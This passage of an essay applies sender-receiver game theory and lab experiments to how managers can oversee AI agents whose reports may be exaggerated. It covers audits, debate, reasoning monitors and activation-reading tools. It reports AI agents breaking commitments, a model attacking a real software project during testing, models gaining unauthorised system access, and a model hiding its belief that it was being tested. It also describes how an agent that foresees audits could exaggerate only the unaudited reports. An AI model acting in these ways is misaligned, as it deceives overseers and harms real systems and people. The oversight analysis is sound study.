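Lies that investors could detect became much rarer. Undetectable lies fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. Among senders who lied, 47.4 percent of those with a fixed partner told only undetectable lies and truthfully announced three stars when they had them, compared with 8.6 percent of those whose partners changed.

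No single card could expose these lies, but an investor who kept count of the announcements could have become suspicious without knowing which were false. An honest sender announces two or three stars half the time on average. Senders with fixed partners did so 72 percent of the time, or about 19 times in 27 rounds. An honest sender would have less than a 3 percent chance of doing so 19 or more times.

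Tergiman and Villeval measured how far each sender's announcements departed from the honest odds and found little sign that investors responded to the difference. As the rounds went on, investors became less willing to invest after a claim of two stars, but they mostly reacted to open contradictions and missed the statistical pattern that a behavior test would check. A manager who waits for a report to be plainly contradicted could miss steady exaggeration in the same way.

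### Whether experience makes receivers deeper

If receivers learned to reason at higher levels with practice, the overseer's disadvantage might disappear over time. In several experiments, communication did change with repetition, but it often became less informative.

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) found that senders overcommunicated in the early rounds, then drifted towards sending the same message whatever the state. Receivers read too much into the messages. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private information about their own preferences compete to influence a receiver. Exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. Models of step-by-step reasoning and learning explained only part of this behavior, although it resembles senders moving to higher levels of reasoning. A simple habit of exaggerating fitted it better.

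Longer relationships don't necessarily make reports more honest. In the experiment in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2020), ongoing pairs often ended up with uninformative messages, even though honest reporting was a possible equilibrium, because they failed to agree on how to share the gains from honest information. Honest reporting emerged when receivers could reward senders for it. This suggests that overseers may achieve more by rewarding accurate bad news than by waiting for experience to make them better at decoding reports.

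Simplifying the task may also help more than practice. Hsieh and Wang classified more senders as level 2 when students played their three-state game than when the same students played the five-state version.

People's beliefs about their opponent can also affect how well they play. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), 29 people played repeated games against programs that modelled their opponents to different depths. Participants believed they were playing hide-and-seek against each other in one version and choosing between slot machines in the other. The choices and feedback were the same, but in the hide-and-seek version participants beat the programs that modelled them, while in the slot-machine version they lost to these programs.

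A manager who sees an agent as just a tool may be at the same disadvantage, though these participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, and overseers often don't. Looking for intentions can also backfire. Alon reports in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that deeper simulated players resisted manipulation better but also tended to see intent in random or harmless behavior, as a paranoid person might.

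The AI's behavior may change while the overseer is still learning about it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often AI agents broke their commitments over ten rounds of play with copies of the same model. In one game, Claude agents broke every commitment in the first round, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that. In another, the rate for GPT agents rose from 10 percent in the first round to between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth. An observer who judged them by the first round would have trusted the Claude agents too little and the GPT agents too much.

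## How overseeing an AI differs from the laboratory game

In the cheap-talk game, one sender with a known bias sends messages to one receiver. Sending a message doesn't itself change either player's payoff, nobody can check whether the message is true, and the receiver can't examine the sender's reasoning. In most experiments, the players are also new to the game. Real oversight differs on each of these points, often but not always in the overseer's favour. For example, a manager can open an agent's log, ask a second AI system or run the agent again on the same code, without waiting for a suspicious pattern to build up in the agent's record.

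### Lying costs and audits

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who can lie but is penalized for it. The sender knows a state t between 0 and 1, claims that it is m, and incurs a penalty of k(m − t)². Random audits are one possible source of this penalty. The receiver is fully rational and knows both the sender's bias b and the penalty weight k, so the results assume a receiver who interprets claims much better than most managers do.

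The sender exaggerates in almost every state, although the receiver sees through it. An honest report would backfire, because the receiver expects inflation and would subtract it anyway. In low states, each state leads to a different claim and the receiver can recover the truth exactly. But no claim can exceed 1, so senders in the highest states all claim 1 and the receiver cannot tell those states apart. For a bias of 0.1, Kartik's formulas give the following results for the simplest equilibrium of this kind:

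| Cost of lying, k | What the receiver learns | Exaggeration just below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | At most, whether the state is above 0.3 | – |
| 0.25 | The exact state, if below 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 1 | The exact state, if below 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 4 | The exact state, if below 0.96 | 0.025 |

Even a modest lying cost greatly increases what a rational reader can learn. It also changes whether the overseer does better to read the report or let the agent decide. If the agent decides, it chooses S + b and the overseer loses b². Under cheap talk, a rational receiver with squared losses does better to let the sender decide whenever the bias is small enough for messages to carry any information. Kartik finds that reading the report becomes the better choice once k reaches 0.25. An overseer who reads reports but stays exactly one step behind the agent also loses b², and so does no better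 than by handing over the decision.

When penalties apply only to false statements, a sender can stay silent without penalty. Kartik shows that the results still hold if the receiver treats silence as a sign of the worst possible state. But if a manager assumes that silence means the job is done, penalties for false claims could teach the agent to leave gaps unmentioned. A report form that requires the number of files opened would prevent this.

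To see how audits create a lying cost, suppose the company checks a share p of the agent's reports after release and penalises any exaggeration it finds. The manager believes every report. If the penalty is f times the square of the exaggeration x, the expected penalty is pf·x². This is the quadratic lying cost from the earlier calculation, with c = pf, so the agent exaggerates by b/(1 + pf). Auditing twice as many reports therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The shape of the penalty also matters, as this calculation for b = 1 illustrates:

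| Share audited | Exaggeration if the penalty is 8x² | If the penalty is 8x | If the penalty is 8 for any exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The squared penalty makes every lie smaller but never eliminates lying, because the penalty for a very small exaggeration is close to zero. The flat penalty has no effect until p is above 12.5 percent, and then it stops exaggeration completely. But it punishes small honest mistakes as heavily as large lies, which could teach the agent to understate its work or avoid definite claims.

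A penalty works on an AI system only if it affects training or something else that the system's behavior responds to. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot tell which reports the company will audit. If it can, it will make those reports accurate and exaggerate in the rest as though p were zero.

### Checking part of a report

Auditors rarely have time to check everything, and the agent may influence what they look at. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied both problems in an experiment with 192 people in Nottingham. The sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and reported their values. The receiver saw one of the cards, then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders always wanted the receiver to accept, but receivers earned a point only for accepting hands that totalled at least 11 or rejecting those that didn't.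 In one version the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other the sender chose.

Senders misreported about 80 percent of bad hands in both versions. Receivers still made the right decision 78 percent of the time when they chose the card and 77 percent when the sender chose it. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56 percent of the time, so seeing half the evidence helped a great deal, and letting the sender choose which half did no significant harm.

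When senders could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. A receiver who expects this can allow for it. When receivers could choose which card to check, they checked the higher claim only 65 percent of the time, although Burdea and colleagues found that always doing so would have been close to the best strategy. Receivers were also too ready to accept when the card they checked matched the report. A manager who confirms one of the agent's claims could likewise be too ready to trust the others.

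The result for evidence chosen by the sender probably depends on the sender having only two cards. The higher of two cards is a 9 in 21 percent of hands, but the highest of twenty is a 9 in 91 percent, so the receiver learns almost nothing about the other cards from seeing it. An agent that reviews hundreds of files can nearly always find one it reviewed well, so the manager should choose the sample, and the agent should not know the choice in advance.

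### Competing senders

Getting reports from two agents seems an obvious way to keep each honest. *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, tested how competition affects promises. A sender had $10 to divide and promised the receiver a share, but could later give any amount. The receiver could refuse to play, which left everyone with $2. In the competitive version, two senders made promises and the receiver chose between them.

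Across all the laboratory rounds, competition raised the average promise from $4.90 to $5.90. It did not significantly change what senders gave, what receivers expected to get or how often they agreed to play. With one sender, promises of $6 were rare, and more than half of them left the receiver with nothing. With two senders, fewer than a fifth of $6 promises did, and a promise of $6 led to about the same payment as a promise of $5.

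The change in meaning is itself a problem for an overseer who applies a fixed discount to reports. A rule that works for one agent's reports may fail when several agents compete for the same job, even if the work is the same. Receivers also do not always adjust. *Trust Me* (Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter, 2022), which studied a different game, found that competition produced a great deal of lying, which receivers failed to recognise, and did not improve overall welfare.

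In both experiments the senders competed for the receiver's favour, whereas AI debate rewards each sender for exposing the other's errors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but a tool showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor a debate. For judges that were weaker language models, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

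Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges and a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate consistently worked better than having a single AI argue for a randomly assigned answer. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone, but on other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

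Those debaters are now much weaker than the best models, and the genuine quotations gave judges some evidence they could trust. The researchers also assigned the debaters opposite sides, which gave them a reason to contradict each other. Two coding agents that both benefit when a release goes ahead have no such reason, and two copies of the same model may overlook the same defect.

### Groups of overseers

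A company might instead ask several managers to vote on each release. *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-Receiver Games* (Landi and Colucci, 2008) extends Crawford's model to receivers who decide by majority. Its example is Osama bin Laden's video message to Americans just before the 2004 presidential election. In the model, one sender knows which of two states is true and has interests opposed to the voters'. Without a message, the voters would have no reason to prefer either option.

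A Sophisticated sender lies if more than half of the voters are Believers and tells the truth if more than half are Inverters. In both cases, it gets the outcome it wants in every state. In Crawford's game, managers who avoided the majority's mistake could protect themselves, but here they suffer the result of the majority's vote even if they vote correctly.

The sender can also win without such a majority. If most senders are Truthtellers, Sophisticated voters are right to believe the message, so a Sophisticated sender can deceive them along with the Believers. The sender loses this advantage only when no fixed type makes up more than half of either side.

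A simple calculation illustrates what this means for a committee. Suppose the agent reports that a defective release is safe. Managers who believe the report vote to ship, and the others open the log and vote against. If the company picks committee members at random from a large pool, the chance of shipping is:

| Share of managers who believe reports | One manager | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
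|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 73% |

Adding voters to a committee makes a mistake less likely when most managers open the log and more likely when most do not. If all the members read reports in the same way, perhaps because they had the same training, adding voters makes no difference, because the committee is as likely to make a mistake as any one member.

The voting rule can matter more than the number of voters. If any one manager could block the release, a committee of nine drawn from the 60 percent pool would ship the defective code only 1 percent of the time. This rule would also cause more unnecessary delays, because a single mistaken objection would be enough to block a release.

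### When the bias is unknown

An overseer may not even know the direction of the agent's bias. An agent penalised in training for every missed defect might describe a thorough review as partial, which would make b negative.

Suppose b is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the agent reports S + b. A manager who subtracts 1 is exactly right half the time and 2 points too low the rest of the time, for an average squared loss of 2. A manager who believes every report is always off by 1 and loses only 1. More generally, if the bias has mean μ and variance σ², a manager who subtracts d loses on average

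(μ − d)² + σ².

The best fixed discount is μ, but it still leaves a loss of σ². If the agent anticipates the discount and adds it back, the manager loses μ² + σ² whatever the discount is.

Landi and Colucci also consider voters who don't know whether the sender's interests match theirs. If the sender is more likely to be a friend than an enemy, there is an equilibrium in which it credibly reveals the option it prefers and the voters follow its advice, knowing that it will sometimes mislead them. If the sender is more likely to be an enemy, their earlier result still holds, and the sender can exploit any type of voter that forms a majority. Even then, the voters benefit in the states where both sides want the same thing.

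Audits can help here even without penalties, because they measure the bias. If exaggeration varies from report to report with a standard deviation of one point, comparing 25 reports with their logs would estimate the average exaggeration to within about 0.4 points. Discounting later reports by that average would work as long as the agent didn't respond to the discount and the bias was similar across tasks.

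### Running the sender again and looking inside

A human adviser remembers questions they have already answered, but a company can restart an AI agent from the same point with no memory of its earlier attempts, changing one detail each time. For example, if the company varied only what it told the agent about the manager's discount, it could test whether the agent adapts to its reader.

Repeating the question is less useful, because an agent that always adds a point to the true value S will still average S + 1 over a hundred attempts. Copies of the agent that check each other's work will share its bias.

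The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, used this method after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of its tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent. But when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An overseer who had only questioned a copy would have wrongly predicted what the model would do.

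Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning as a promising safeguard, but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile. By December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning revealed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

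Overseers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a belief would let an agent behave well only during audits. However, the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

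Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

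A warning from such a monitor would therefore give a manager reason to open the log, but the absence of a warning would not prove that a report was honest. Some inflated reports may also come from agents that believe them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes recent incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, partly to motivated reasoning. If an agent had convinced itself that an incomplete review was good enough, a tool that looked for known falsehoods might find nothing.

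### One model and many overseers

Thousands of managers may rely on the same AI model, so a way of writing reports that misleads one of them can mislead many.

Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 2 percent chance that their reviewer has a habit that hides serious defects. If they use separate human reviewers whose habits are independent, about 20 companies will have the problem, and almost never more than 35. If they all use the same AI model, the expected number is still 20, but there is a 98 percent chance that none will have the problem and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 will.

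Sharing a model also makes problems easier to find and fix. If each of the 1,000 managers audited one report and they pooled the results, they could measure the average exaggeration to within about 0.06 points, assuming the same standard deviation as before. One round of retraining could then correct it for every manager. But somebody has to collect the audits, because a manager will learn very little from auditing a single report.

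### Beyond first responses

Level-k models work best for people who are new to a situation. Landi and Colucci chose this approach for the 2004 video because the video was so unusual that voters had no chance to learn from earlier cases or judge the sender by its reputation. But oversight is ongoing, and organisations can change its rules even if the people who read the reports never learn to reason more deeply.

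After its own incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluations at the start of October, about two months after it disclosed the incident. Anthropic also changed its containment and monitoring, and developed new practices for outside evaluators. None of these changes required anyone to work out how many steps ahead the model was reasoning.

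But the events that prompted these changes were conspicuous, because AI agents had acted against real people and systems. A report that makes a review sound one point better than it was may never cause an incident that anyone traces back to it. New models also arrive every few months, and a rule that suits one model's reports may not suit the next. Unless an organisation audits reports routinely, its managers could spend much of their time making first responses to a model whose reports they have not yet learned to interpret.
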